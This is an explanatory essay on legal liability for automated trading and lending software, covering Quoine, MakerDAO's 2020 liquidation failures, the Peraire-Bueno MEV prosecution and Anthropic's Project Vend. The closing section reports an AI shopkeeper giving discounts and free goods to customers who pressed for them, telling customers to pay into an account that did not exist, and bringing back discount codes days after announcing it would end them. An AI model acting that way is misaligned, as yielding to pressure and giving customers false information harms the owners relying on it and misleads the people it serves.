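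With an LLM agent, more people might count as the programmer. The company that trained the model may never have thought about ether, while the principal may have typed only "sell at a good price". The trial judge compared trading software with a kitchen blender, for which the relevant knowledge is that of the person who puts in the ingredients and switches it on, whereas for a robot or trading program it is the programmer's. An LLM agent resembles both, because what it does depends on how its developers built it and on what its principal asks for.

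The majority's decision to count knowledge gained after programming is more useful here. Once a firm examines its records and sees that its program earns more by holding back, it knows this, whether a person or a program devised the strategy. The drawback is that a firm can remain ignorant by not looking. Judges treat deliberately shutting one's eyes to the obvious as actual knowledge, but a firm that never runs the analysis may not have done that.

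### Proposals for systems that are not deterministic

The Law Commission of England and Wales, an independent body that recommends changes to the law, took up these problems in July 2025. Its paper *AI and the Law* (2025) has sections on the mental element of legal wrongs and on who might be liable. The Commission made no proposals for reform at that stage, according to MLex's *UK Law Commission highlights AI’s impact on law, potential remedies* (2025).

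PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* describes one of the Commission's examples, in which a company lets an AI system write to investors without anyone checking each statement. If a statement is false and the offence requires someone to have known that, prosecutors may have nobody to charge. The charges against the Peraire-Bueno brothers over trades between bots raised a related difficulty about intent. According to the law firm Wiggin, the Commission uses the term "liability gap" for a case in which no person or company is liable for what an AI system does.

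Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports that the Commission's most radical option is to give some AI systems legal personality. Such a system could be sued in its own name, as a company can. But it could pay only from money someone had set aside for it, and a court would still need a way to decide what knowledge to attribute to it.

English lawyers are also working out how far existing law applies to AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, whose 2019 statement on cryptoassets the Singapore judges discussed, has consulted on a similar statement about liability for harm caused by AI. Sharman and Lanzkron, in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce publishes consultation on its Legal Statement on Liability*, note that the new statement covers private law, which includes contracts and compensation but not crime.

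In Singapore, *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers whose state of mind counts when such a system makes a contract with no person involved at the time, a question *Quoine* left open. Mance's approach offers one answer. His hypothetical trader needs to know only the price and the state of the market, so a court could apply the same test whether a programmer, a learning rule or a language model had produced the offer. The test would work for obvious pricing errors, but not for offences that require proof of what a particular person intended.

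Lawmakers can also make a firm responsible regardless of what anyone knew. The American market access rule worked this way in the Knight Capital case, and payment law works similarly for some unauthorised payments. This is harder for collusion, because a regulator would have to define the forbidden behaviour by its outward pattern, and a trader who buys 3 units instead of 4 may be colluding or may just be cautious.

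## MakerDAO, 2020: when the monitoring bots did not bid

Quoine's own software monitored its customers' loans and closed them out when the collateral fell short. MakerDAO, a lending system made of smart contracts on Ethereum, left this work to outsiders who ran bots for profit. When the price of ether collapsed on 12 March 2020, some of those bots stopped bidding, and others bought borrowers' ether at auction for almost nothing.

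### What a liquidation bot does

A lending contract can't start a sale by itself, so someone has to watch for loans whose collateral falls short and pay for the transaction that starts the sale. According to *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* (2026), any user can do this, but in practice specialised bots do most of it. MakerDAO calls these bots and the people who run them keepers.

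A MakerDAO borrower locks collateral in a "vault" and receives Dai, a currency pegged to the dollar, which the system creates for the loan. Kjaeer (2021), in *Quantitative analysis of makerDAOs liquidation system*, gives the rules for ether. The collateral had to be worth at least 150% of the debt, and a borrower who fell below that paid a 13% penalty. With invented numbers, a liquidation went like this:

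1. A borrower locks up 10 ether at $200 each and takes out 1,000 Dai. The collateral is worth 200% of the debt.
2. Ether falls to $145, so the collateral is worth only 145% of the debt.
3. A bot asks the contract to liquidate the vault. The contract checks the ratio, seizes the ether and adds the penalty, so it now needs 1,130 Dai.
4. Keepers bid rising amounts of Dai for all 10 ether, up to 1,130.
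5. Once someone has bid 1,130, keepers compete to accept less ether for it. The winner takes 8.2 ether, worth $1,189, and makes $59 before fees.
6. The borrower gets back 1.8 ether, worth $261, and keeps the 1,000 Dai.

The borrower has lost $189, the sum of the penalty and the keeper's profit. The second round of bidding keeps that profit small only if at least two keepers take part.

| | Keepers compete | One keeper bids zero |
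|---|---|---|
| Winner pays | 1,130 Dai | Nothing |
| Winner receives | 8.2 ether ($1,189) | 10 ether ($1,450) |
| Borrower gets back | 1.8 ether ($261) | Nothing |
| Dai left without collateral | None | 1,000 |

Other lending systems skip the auction. *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a peer-reviewed paper, describes how a bot on Aave or Compound could repay up to half of a failing loan and take collateral at a fixed discount. In the paper's example, a bot repays $4,200 of an $8,400 loan, receives ether worth $4,620 and makes $420. Liquidating a loan this way takes one transaction instead of hours, but it often sells more of the borrower's collateral than is necessary to make the loan safe again.

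### Oracles and transaction fees

MakerDAO's contracts got the price of ether from an oracle. Approved firms and individuals each signed a price, and a contract took the median. If three of them report $95, $100 and $110, the median is $100. If the first falsely reports $1 instead, the median is still $100, but the average drops to about $70. An attacker would need to control half the sources to move the price at will. A second contract then held each new price back for an hour, which gave borrowers time to add collateral or repay.

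Every step also requires a transaction fee. On Ethereum, the fee is the amount of computation (measured in "gas") multiplied by the price the sender offers per unit. Blocks have limited space, so miners tended to pick the transactions that paid most. When many people want to transact at once, a sender who offers too little may wait for hours.

### 12 and 13 March 2020

Panic about COVID-19 drove down shares and cryptocurrencies together. Ether lost more than 30% of its value within a few hours and, according to MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020), over 50% in a day and a half. The Ethereum network became congested as people tried to sell or to rescue their loans. Consensys, an Ethereum software company, reported that the average gas price reached 78 gwei (billionths of an ether) on March 12 and 85 on March 13, compared with about 12 in the days that followed. Many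 borrowers tried to add collateral but couldn't get their transactions through.

Keepers liquidated 4,574 ether vaults and parts of vaults that week, after never liquidating more than 200 in any previous week. MakerDAO counted about 1,200 failing vaults, which led to 4,447 auctions because the system split large vaults into several lots.

Only about four keepers were active. The Maker Foundation, which had developed the system, ran one of them, and technical problems kept its bot from bidding for several hours. Another keeper ran out of Dai. The other two bid practically zero.

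Dai ran short partly because of how the auctions worked. A bid locked up the keeper's Dai until someone outbid it or the auction ended. The winner then held ether and, before bidding again, had to trade it for Dai on exchanges that were also struggling. Borrowers also wanted Dai to repay their loans, and its price on Coinbase rose to almost $1.13.

The fees were less of an obstacle than they sound. A bid that used 200,000 units of gas would have cost 0.017 ether at the higher daily average, little to pay for a chance at 10 ether. Fees within the day probably went much higher than the average, but a good bot could have offered more. Many bots couldn't raise their fees properly. Ethereum processes each account's transactions in numbered order, so if the fee on number 51 is too low and the network drops it, number 52 can't go through, however high its fee. Kjaeer reports that many bots never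 checked whether their earlier transactions had succeeded. The Maker Foundation's bot also lacked a proper strategy for setting fees, and its developers added a better one on 13 March.

A zero bid won if nobody beat it within ten minutes. Angry users later asked why MakerDAO had cut this period from three days, according to a CoinDesk opinion piece. Short auctions suit keepers in a calm market because their money comes back sooner and the price has less time to move. But on 12 March, ten minutes was often too short to get a rival bid into a block.

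Kjaeer counted how many auctions of ether raised enough to cover the debt and the penalty:

| Period | Auctions | Share that covered the debt |
|---|---|---|
| Before 12 March 2020 | 626 | 97% |
| 12–13 March | 4,094 | 30% |
| 14–16 March | 102 | 62% |
| 17 March–17 November | 356 | 100% |

CoinDesk reported that liquidators paid almost nothing in more than a third of the liquidations, that bids of zero caused $8.325 million in losses, and that the largest vault lost 35,000 ether. Qin and colleagues collected data on 28,138 liquidations on four lending systems over two years. They estimate that liquidators made a profit of $13.13 million from MakerDAO's auctions in March 2020, about four-fifths of everything they earned on MakerDAO in the whole period. The estimate assumes that liquidators sold the ether immediately at the oracle's price. Oracle prices lagged the falling market, so the real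 profit may have been lower.

Qin and colleagues also found an average of only 1.99 bidders per MakerDAO auction. About two-thirds of the auctions in their data took place during the crash, so the average is weak evidence about competition on ordinary days. Nearly all auctions before March had covered their debts, so MakerDAO had little sign that the system depended on so few bots.

It is unclear whether anyone caused the congestion deliberately. Kjaeer cites an outside analysis, without checking its data, that says attackers flooded the network with cheap transactions and replaced some of them more than 20 times a minute. This could have overloaded some nodes and distorted the fee estimates that bots used. MakerDAO said in April 2020 that there was not enough evidence to confirm or rule out an attack.

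### Who paid

The auctions left about 5.4 million Dai in circulation with no collateral behind it. Under MakerDAO's rules, holders of its MKR token vote on how the system works and in return bear its losses. When there is a shortfall, the contracts create and sell new MKR until they have covered it. By 29 March they had sold 20,980 MKR for 5.3 million Dai, or about 253 Dai each. The sales protected holders of Dai but left existing MKR holders with a smaller share of the system.

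The rule did not help the borrowers. The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) reports that MKR holders decided against compensating them in September 2020, and that they had lost up to $2.5 million more than they would have if the auctions had worked. This is much less than the value of the ether sold for nothing, because most of that ether would have gone towards repaying debts anyway and the borrowers kept the Dai they had borrowed. Still, the MKR holders voting on compensation would probably have had to pay it themselves.

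One borrower, who said he had lost over $200,000 in ether, sued the Maker Foundation and related organisations, claiming they had led borrowers to believe that a liquidation could cost them at most 13%. The project's white paper said this figure could vary, according to CoinDesk's *$28M MakerDAO 'Black Thursday' Lawsuit Moves to Arbitration* (2020). The case went to arbitration under the foundation's terms of service but was back in federal court by February 2023. That month a judge dismissed all the claims, which were for misrepresentation and negligence, according to *Maker Defendants Win Dismissal of ‘Black Thursday’ Class Action* (2023) by Skadden, the defendants' law firm. The judge allowed an amended complaint, which named only Maker Ecosystem Growth Holdings. The company settled for $1.16 million while denying wrongdoing, according to Blockworks' *Maker firm settles for $1.16M with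 users liquidated in Covid crash*. The judge approved the settlement on 9 February 2024, almost four years after the crash, according to Bloomberg Law's *$1.16 Million Crypto Platform Class Settlement Approved by Judge* (2024). The payment was about 4% of the $28 million in CoinDesk's headline.

### Incentives in place of duties

The lawsuit was about what the organisations behind MakerDAO had told borrowers, and it did not name the keepers. Keeper operators had never agreed to bid, so those who stayed out broke no promise. The two who bid zero followed the auction's rules. Attribution is fairly easy here and the explanation is mostly known, but liability is missing because the harm came largely from a lack of bids, which nobody was required to make.

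Spending limits and price bands don't help much when bots fail to bid, since they can block an action but can't make anyone take one. If MakerDAO's contract had refused bids below half the oracle's price, it would not have given the ether away. But unless someone bid at least that much, the ether would have stayed unsold and the debts open while the price kept falling.

MakerDAO could have paid a firm to bid in all market conditions. Stock exchanges similarly require market makers to quote prices, though the stub quotes of 2010 showed that market makers can meet this duty with prices far from the market. A duty to bid would at least have given the borrowers someone to claim against. But it might not have saved the auctions, since the Maker Foundation wanted the system to survive, ran its own bot and still failed to bid for hours.

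### The new auctions

On 13 March, MKR holders voted to change the auction settings, giving keepers six hours instead of ten minutes to beat a bid. The holders also accepted USDC, another dollar-pegged currency, as collateral, so that not all of the collateral would fall with the crypto market. An upgrade later in 2020 capped how much debt could be at auction at once. MakerDAO's *The Maker Protocol’s Liquidations System Upgrade 1.2 Is Live* says the upgrade also came with more reliable software for keepers.

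The larger change went to a vote in April 2021. *StableSims* (2022), a simulation study of the new design, attributes the change to the danger that a near-zero opening bid would go unchallenged. MakerDAO's *MIP45* (2021), the specification, replaces rising bids with a price that starts above the oracle's and falls until someone buys. A keeper can buy part of the ether and receives it at once, so its Dai is never locked up. It doesn't need Dai of its own, because it can take the ether, sell it elsewhere and pay the auction in one transaction, which fails as a whole if the payment doesn't arrive.

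The new auctions also have a floor. With the example values in *MIP45*, the price starts at 120% of the oracle's price, and the auction stops selling once it has fallen to 60% of where it started:

- lowest sale price = 0.6 × 1.2 × oracle price = 72% of the oracle price

Nobody can win with a bid of zero as long as the oracle price is roughly right. But that price is one to two hours old. If the market has fallen by more than 28% in that time, the auction price never falls low enough to attract a buyer, and someone has to restart the auction at a newer price. That takes another transaction, so the system can pay keepers a flat fee plus a percentage for starting or restarting an auction. *MIP45* warns that if the reward is too large, keepers could liquidate a vault in many small pieces just to collect it.

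A circuit breaker lets MKR holders halt new liquidations, restarts or all auction activity without the usual waiting period for changes. MakerDAO also raised the rewards and added a floor, but keepers still have no obligation to bid.

In April 2025 Sky, formerly MakerDAO, liquidated a single vault of 67,570 ether worth about $106 million, according to ForkLog's *Market Correction Triggers $106 Million Ethereum Whale Liquidation*. *Optimal Bidding Strategy for Maker Auctions* (2020) gives a total of about $10.4 million for all the auctions of 12 March 2020. But the fall in 2025 was much gentler, at 12.5% in an evening, and one huge vault is easier to handle than thousands of auctions at once.

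### October 2025

On 10 October 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs on Chinese imports, ether fell about 20% in half an hour and some smaller coins fell by more than half in ten minutes. The law firm Seward & Kissel estimates the damage across crypto markets at about $19.3 billion, with at least 1.6 million accounts liquidated.

The bots on Aave, the largest DeFi lender, mostly worked. Chaos Labs (2025), Aave's risk manager, reported about $180 million of liquidations and only about $500,000 of actual or expected bad debt, or 0.3% of the amount liquidated. Aave made a net profit of $1.5 million. However, Chaos Labs was partly assessing its own work, and the market recovered quickly. Some price updates reached Aave up to five blocks late, by which time the oracle's price for one coin differed from the market price by 45%. Chaos Labs acknowledged that such delays could have caused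 larger losses if the fall had lasted longer.

The old weakness reappeared on a small scale in one loan, which no bot would liquidate because there was nothing to earn. It had $2 of collateral left against a debt of about $88,000. Venus, another lender, ended up with about $1.38 million of bad debt, according to Chaos Labs' *Market Volatility Risk Update* (2025). On Aave's forum, borrowers who thought the system had taken too much of their collateral asked about refunds. Other users told them that everyone was responsible for their own position.

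Aave protected some borrowers by not using the market price of USDe, a dollar-pegged token. Its risk managers had fixed the price to that of another dollar-pegged token, so when USDe dropped on the exchange Binance, the drop did not cause any loans on Aave to fail. Blockworks notes that this approach could leave lenders with bad debt if USDe ever really lost its backing. Binance said it paid $283 million to users whose positions it had liquidated when USDe and two other assets fell, though The Defiant could not verify the figure.

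Hyperliquid, a futures exchange, has a last resort that doesn't depend on anyone choosing to bid. If the market can't absorb losing positions, the exchange closes them against the positions of profitable traders, a process known as auto-deleveraging. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) counts $2.047 billion of positions closed this way on 10 October, across 75 coins. The profitable traders must give up part of their gains. The amount is hard to work out, and *Autodeleveraging* (2025) had to reconstruct it from public data that left out parts of the settlement process.

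### Wrong prices in 2026

In several 2026 failures, the bots reacted promptly, but to false prices. In February, Moonwell, a smaller lender, installed new oracle code for cbETH, a token that represents ether held to earn rewards. One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether, or roughly $2,200. The code left out the step that converts ether into dollars and reported a price of $1.12, so loans backed by cbETH appeared to far exceed the value of their collateral. Bots liquidated 1,096 cbETH and left Moonwell with $1.78 million of bad debt, according to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*.

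A Moonwell contributor had written the code with Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model. Mikko Ohtamaa of the company Trading Strategy argued that an automated test would have caught the error regardless of who wrote the code, and that nobody had included a test for whether the price was plausible. Moonwell's monitoring detected the fault, and the team quickly stopped new borrowing. But any correction to the oracle required five days of voting and waiting, and the liquidations continued meanwhile. Such delays protect users against hasty or malicious changes, so an emergency stop that bypasses them, like MakerDAO's, needs to be narrow in scope.

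A contract could also reject any price that has moved too far since the last update. This check would have blocked a fall of more than 99.9%, but a tight limit would also reject true prices in a crash, and bad loans would accumulate.

In March a much smaller error hit Aave. Chaos Labs ran a safeguard that capped the price of one token relative to another to prevent manipulation, and a mismatched timestamp set the cap 2.85% too low. Protos' *Oracle error adds to turmoil at DeFi giant Aave* reports that this triggered almost $27 million of liquidations among borrowers close to the limit. Liquidators made about 500 ether. Aave had no bad debt, and Chaos Labs' founder promised to reimburse every affected user, using 154 ether recovered from the liquidations and money from Aave's treasury. MakerDAO's borrowers had received no such promise. It probably helped that the cause was a single mistake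 by a known firm and that the treasury could afford the reimbursement.

On 4 September, wrong prices from an oracle called Pragma led to the liquidation of 47 loans on Vesu, affecting about $3 million of collateral. Whale Alert's *Vesu says faulty Pragma oracle caused $3 million in abnormal liquidations* (2026), a brief automated summary, says that Vesu's own contracts worked as intended and that Vesu was trying to recover the money with Pragma and others.

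Aave faced a far larger loss in 2026, when an exploit left rsETH, another ether-based token it accepted as collateral, without full backing. Faster bots are little help when the collateral has lost the value the loan was based on. Aave projected about $123.7 million of bad debt if all rsETH holders shared the loss, and $230.1 million if it fell only on those holding the token on secondary networks built on top of Ethereum, according to Value the Markets' *Aave Reports on rsETH Exploit Fallout and Potential Bad Debt Risks*.

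## The Peraire-Bueno prosecution: can a trading bot be defrauded?

Several bots may detect the same failing loan, but only the first transaction to reach the lending contract earns the reward. Whoever decides the order of transactions can therefore profit from it or sell places in the queue. In April 2023 two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, took about $25 million from bots that profited from transaction order. American prosecutors charged them with fraud, but the jury could not agree on a verdict, and in November 2026 a judge acquitted the brothers.

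### The queue for the next block

A transaction sent to Ethereum normally waits in a public holding area called the mempool. Every 12 seconds, the network gives one participant, called a validator, the chance to add a block of transactions. Validators, which replaced miners in 2022, each deposit at least 32 ether, and the network can confiscate some of it if they break certain rules. Those rules don't require validators to process transactions in the order they arrive, so a validator can leave transactions out, rearrange them or insert its own.

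The profit available from doing this is called maximal extractable value (MEV). Philip Daian and colleagues gave the first systematic account of it in *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), using the original term, "miner extractable value". They observed arbitrage bots outbidding one another on fees to get to the front of the queue, and warned that a large enough profit could tempt miners to rewrite recent blocks to capture it.

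The total is hard to measure because outsiders must infer from the ledger which trades belonged together. *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value*, by Kaihua Qin, Liyi Zhou and Arthur Gervais, estimates it at about $540 million between December 2018 and August 2021, including about $174 million from sandwich trades. That estimate predates validators, so it is a poor guide to today's total.

### How a sandwich trade works

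A sandwich trade exploits the way many DeFi exchanges set prices. The exchange holds a pool of two assets and keeps the product of the two quantities constant, so each purchase raises the price for the next buyer. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ether and 1,000,000 tokens, and a user wants to spend 50 ether on tokens. Ignoring fees, the tokens left in the pool afterwards would be:

- 1,000 × 1,000,000 ÷ 1,050 = 952,381

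The user would get the difference, 47,619 tokens. But a bot detects the order in the mempool and arranges to buy just before it and sell just after it.

| Step | Ether in the pool afterwards | Tokens in the pool afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot buys with 25 ether | 1,025 | 975,610 | Bot gets 24,390 tokens |
| User buys with 50 ether | 1,075 | 930,233 | User gets 45,377 tokens |
| Bot sells its tokens | 1,047.5 | 954,623 | Bot gets 27.5 ether |

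The bot makes about 2.5 ether, and the user gets 2,242 fewer tokens. Users can protect themselves by setting the minimum number of tokens they will accept, since the exchange rejects the purchase if it would yield fewer. With a minimum of 47,000, this bot could make at most about 0.7 ether. But if the minimum is too high, ordinary price movements may cause the purchase to fail.

The bot's first purchase is risky on its own, because if the user's order doesn't follow, the bot has pushed up the price and has nobody to sell to. Bot operators therefore send the purchase, the user's order and the bot's sale as a bundle that is supposed to go through in that sequence or not at all.

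By 2024 about 90% of validators used Flashbots' MEV-Boost software to get blocks that already contained such bundles, according to CoinDesk's *How 2 Brothers Allegedly Cheated a Noxious-But-Accepted Ethereum Practice for $25M* (2024). Specialized builders assemble a block and pass it to a relay, an intermediary that keeps the contents hidden. The relay releases the contents only after the validator signs a commitment to propose the block, because otherwise the validator could read the bots' trades and use them for itself. The all-or-nothing condition on a bundle depended on the builder, the relay and the validator, since Ethereum itself did not enforce it.

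### Twelve seconds in April 2023

Prosecutors said the brothers spent months planning to get around this arrangement. According to the indictment, they studied how the bots traded and set up 16 validators. When one of these was due to propose a block, they made eight purchases as bait, which attracted the bots of three traders. Their validator then sent the relay a faulty signature. The relay didn't check it properly and released the block's contents.

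The brothers built their own block, keeping the bots' purchases but replacing the bait with sales. The bots' purchases drove up the price, the brothers sold to them, and the bots were left with nearly worthless tokens. The network fined the brothers' validator 1 ether, then worth about $1,800.

If the relay had checked the signature properly, the contents would have stayed hidden, whatever the validator's owners intended. The bots could also have been better protected: CoinDesk reports that the three bots the brothers targeted lacked certain checks. The fine was an incentive rather than an enforceable limit, and it was far too small to deter anyone from taking $25 million.

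### The trial

Police arrested the brothers in May 2024. The main charge was wire fraud, the federal crime of using electronic communications in a scheme to get money by deception. Prosecutors also charged them with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and to launder money, and Protos' *Code is Law* lists another count, conspiracy to receive stolen property.

The trial began in Manhattan in October 2025. To convict the brothers of fraud, jurors had to agree that the brothers had intentionally made at least one false representation to get money. Prosecutors pointed to the bait, which looked like ordinary purchases, and to the signature, which looked like a commitment to publish the relay's block. They argued that an honest validator keeps that commitment, and that lying to take people's money is as illegal on Ethereum as over the telephone.

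The defence argued that Ethereum has no central authority and relies on economic incentives to guide behaviour, so if those incentives failed to prevent the trade, the system was badly designed but nobody had broken a promise to the traders. Protos' *$25 million Ethereum MEV exploit puts ‘Code Is Law’ on trial* reports that the defence also tried to stop a Flashbots witness from telling the jury how an "honest" validator ought to behave. The defence's description of the case as bots outwitting other bots had some support outside court, because the traders who lost money had been trying to profit at the expense of what they took for an ordinary buyer.

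MEV traders did have unwritten rules, though. Hudson Jameson, who had worked for Flashbots and the Ethereum Foundation, told CoinDesk that running a validator while extracting MEV broke a sort of gentlemen's agreement, and that as far as he knew, nobody else was doing both (*Lo que significa la primera demanda MEV del Departamento de Justicia*, 2024).

The trial lasted almost four weeks. On 7 November, the third day of deliberations, the jurors said they were making no progress, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial. One juror later told prosecutors that "finding the appropriate standard was a struggle for us", according to IBTimes UK's *MIT-Educated Brothers Walk Free as Judge Declares $25 Million Ethereum Heist Mistrial*. Prosecutors asked for a retrial in 2026. In December the DeFi Education Fund (2025), an industry group, offered the judge a brief in support of acquittal.

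### Judge Clarke's acquittal

On 16 November 2026 Clarke ruled that prosecutors had not proved a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that matters to the recipient's decision. She rejected both of the misrepresentations they alleged.

In her view, the bait purchases weren't a promise, because putting a purchase in the mempool doesn't commit anyone to letting a bot sandwich it. As BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* reports, she noted that no trader would agree to that. The purchases were also real, since they went through on the blockchain less than a minute later.

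The signature was a harder question, because it was plainly faulty and the relay released the block after receiving it. Clarke concluded that it wasn't fraud, first because the relay never checked the false parts, so they could not have affected what it did. She also found that prosecutors had failed to show that a validator's signature means "I will publish a valid block". It might mean only that the validator will either propose the block or pay the penalty, and the brothers' validator paid the penalty.

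According to Steptoe, Clarke distinguished the case from spoofing, Navinder Sarao's offence. Regulated markets forbid spoofing, so traders there can treat an order as information about supply or demand. Ethereum had no comparable terms binding the brothers, and the evidence at trial described how the software worked rather than what its users had agreed to do. Clarke did not rule that the brothers had behaved well, or that no other law applied to what they did.

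Prosecutors almost certainly cannot appeal. In *United States v. Martin Linen Supply* (1977), the Supreme Court held that the constitutional ban on trying someone twice bars prosecutors from appealing an acquittal that a judge enters after a jury deadlocks.

### Avraham Eisenberg and Mango Markets

Clarke relied on the 2025 ruling in favour of Avraham Eisenberg, the trader who exploited Mango Markets. In October 2022 Eisenberg bet heavily on the price of MNGO, the platform's own token, then bought enough MNGO on other exchanges to make the price soar. An oracle passed the new price to Mango Markets, which treated his paper profit as collateral and let him borrow other people's deposits against it.

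In April 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities market manipulation and wire fraud, as the Justice Department announced. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three verdicts. He entered an acquittal on the wire fraud charge because there was no false representation, and set aside the two commodities verdicts because prosecutors had brought the case in New York without proving a sufficient connection to it.

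The missing connection to New York was a separate issue from whether manipulating MNGO was legal. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the judge did not accept Eisenberg's argument that whatever the platform allowed was lawful. What Mango Markets' code permitted was relevant to conduct on that platform, but it was no defence to the alleged manipulation of prices on other exchanges, which the judge assessed by its effect on the wider market.

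Prosecutors have appealed Eisenberg's acquittal. They argue that the judge ignored critical evidence and that his ruling would unsettle the traditional understanding of fraud, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. They can appeal because a higher court could restore the jury's guilty verdict without a second trial. If it restored the wire-fraud verdict, Clarke's reasoning would lose much of its support, but the Peraire-Bueno brothers would stay acquitted.

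### Does a program's design amount to a promise?

Clarke accepted that the brothers may have frustrated the purpose of MEV-Boost, but she did not think traders' expectations about software could become promises by the people who use it. Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a crypto policy advocacy group, had worried that the prosecution's theory would let the government impose its own code of conduct on validators, according to Protos. Caution is reasonable here because validators would find it hard to know in advance what such a code prohibited. Sandwich trading, for example, also frustrates ordinary users' expectations, but nobody had charged the sandwich traders.

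But the expectation about signatures was much more specific than a general hope of fair play. The relay existed to keep the block hidden until the validator had committed to it, and the brothers' plan worked only because they knew this. It would be odd if a procedure with no other purpose could never imply a commitment.

Relay operators could settle the matter for future cases by requiring validators to accept written terms before they receive blocks. Steptoe thinks binding terms might have brought the facts of this case closer to spoofing.

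### Who is the victim when software is misled?

The relay received the faulty signature, but the traders lost the money. Neither the relay nor the bots can hold beliefs, so a court has to find another way to connect the false signal to a person. Clarke looked at what the relay's code checked. This approach is precise, but it means that the less a program checks, the harder it is to show that its operator was defrauded. The majority's test in *Quoine* similarly favored parties who inquired less.

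A court could instead ask what would have mattered to the people who ran the relay. They would surely have refused to release the block had they known the signature was faulty. American law already treats careless victims similarly, because a lie can be material even if the victim never read it closely. But almost every exploit uses an input the operator would have rejected if he had thought of it, so this test could turn most exploits of badly written code into fraud.

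The traders were also unsympathetic victims, but that doesn't justify taking their money. The pseudonymous researcher Banteg told CoinDesk that the brothers were no Robin Hoods, because they returned nothing to the users the bots had profited from. Those users had no part in the criminal case. Even after an acquittal, the traders could bring a civil claim, which requires less proof, but they would have to explain in court how their bots made money.

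### Public records and unnamed operators

Anyone could follow the trades on the ledger, and Flashbots published an analysis of them in 2023. Together, these explained most of what had happened, but no broker could tell investigators who owned the addresses, and the charges came 13 months after the trades.

Much of the evidence that prosecutors cited against the brothers came from outside the blockchain. Protos reports that they had set up two companies in advance and that the indictment described online searches such as "how to wash crypto". They allegedly moved the money through several wallets before it reached the companies' exchange accounts, and a foreign authority ordered $3 million of it frozen along the way. Companies, exchange accounts and search histories can identify a person in a way that a blockchain address alone does not. Eisenberg was easier to find because, within days of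 his trades, he had publicly defended them as a legal strategy.

Ethereum could fine the brothers' validator without knowing who owned it, because its owners had to put down a deposit. Such a fine cannot exceed the deposit. Even if Ethereum had confiscated the minimum deposits of all 16 of the brothers' validators, the 512 ether would have been worth about $920,000, less than 4% of what the traders lost.

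## Project Vend and Alpha Arena: language models given real money

The bots in the Peraire-Bueno case could make only the kinds of trade their owners had programmed. In 2025, two companies gave language models control of money and let them choose how to use it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a Claude model run a small shop in its office. Nof1, an AI company that studies financial markets, gave six models $10,000 each to trade. The shop lost money in its first phase, and four of the six trading models also lost money.

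### How an LLM agent acts

A language model produces only text, so other software has to carry out its requests. When a model runs a shop, the text it receives might contain the shop's instructions, a description of each tool, its own notes and a customer's message asking for a certain brand of chocolate milk. The model writes a request to search the web for wholesalers. A program runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model then writes its next request, perhaps to set a price or reply to the customer.

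An agent can respond to a request for chocolate milk even if nobody has written a rule for it beforehand. Earlier financial programs automated a narrow task, such as predicting a price or executing an order. A MakerDAO keeper, for example, could bid for collateral but could not answer a borrower's e-mail. Gong points out that an agent can gather information, interpret it, choose an action and monitor the result.

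This flexibility makes an agent harder to predict. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how much chance matters. If *p* is a token's original probability and *T* is the temperature, the software uses:

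- weight of the token = *p* to the power of 1/*T*, with all the weights then scaled to add up to 1

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, an agent has a 70% chance of choosing "buy" and a 30% chance of choosing "hold". At a temperature of 0.6, the odds become about 80% and 20%, so it still holds one time in five. Near zero it would almost always buy, but only if it received exactly the same text again, and in a live market the text changes at every step. Each token also depends on the ones before it, so one different word early on can lead to a different trade. The judges in *Quoine* would not have called such an agent deterministic.

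### Anthropic's shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a trial in spring 2025 in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a shop for about a month. Anthropic's partner was Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company that had already tested models on a simulated vending business, Vending-Bench. The real shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment.

Claudius's instructions were to make a profit and not to order far more than the shop could store. Under these instructions, it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0, though the published version leaves the starting balance blank. Claudius could search the web, chat with customers on Slack and change the prices at the checkout. It could also keep notes, which it needed because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. Its e-mails went only to Andon Labs, whose staff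 stocked the shelves and also acted as the wholesalers without telling Claudius. It had no payment interface, so a person had to handle every purchase.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused orders for harmful items, but it did badly at making money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free.

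Claudius's steepest loss came from tungsten cubes. An employee asked for one as a joke, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It also gave discount codes to people who pressed for them and gave away some goods, including a cube. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense if 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

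Human control of purchases did not prevent these losses, because Claudius could set prices and grant discounts on its own. A checkout that refused sales below cost would have prevented the loss on the cubes, though not the missed sale of the Irn-Bru, and Claudius could still have decided what to stock.

In the second phase, weeks with a loss largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025). Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It now always had access to what it had paid for its stock, and it could collect payment before placing an order. It also had new instructions to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The business expanded to New York and London.

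It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the newer models. Anthropic also changed the tools and instructions over the same months, and employees grew tired of asking for discounts.

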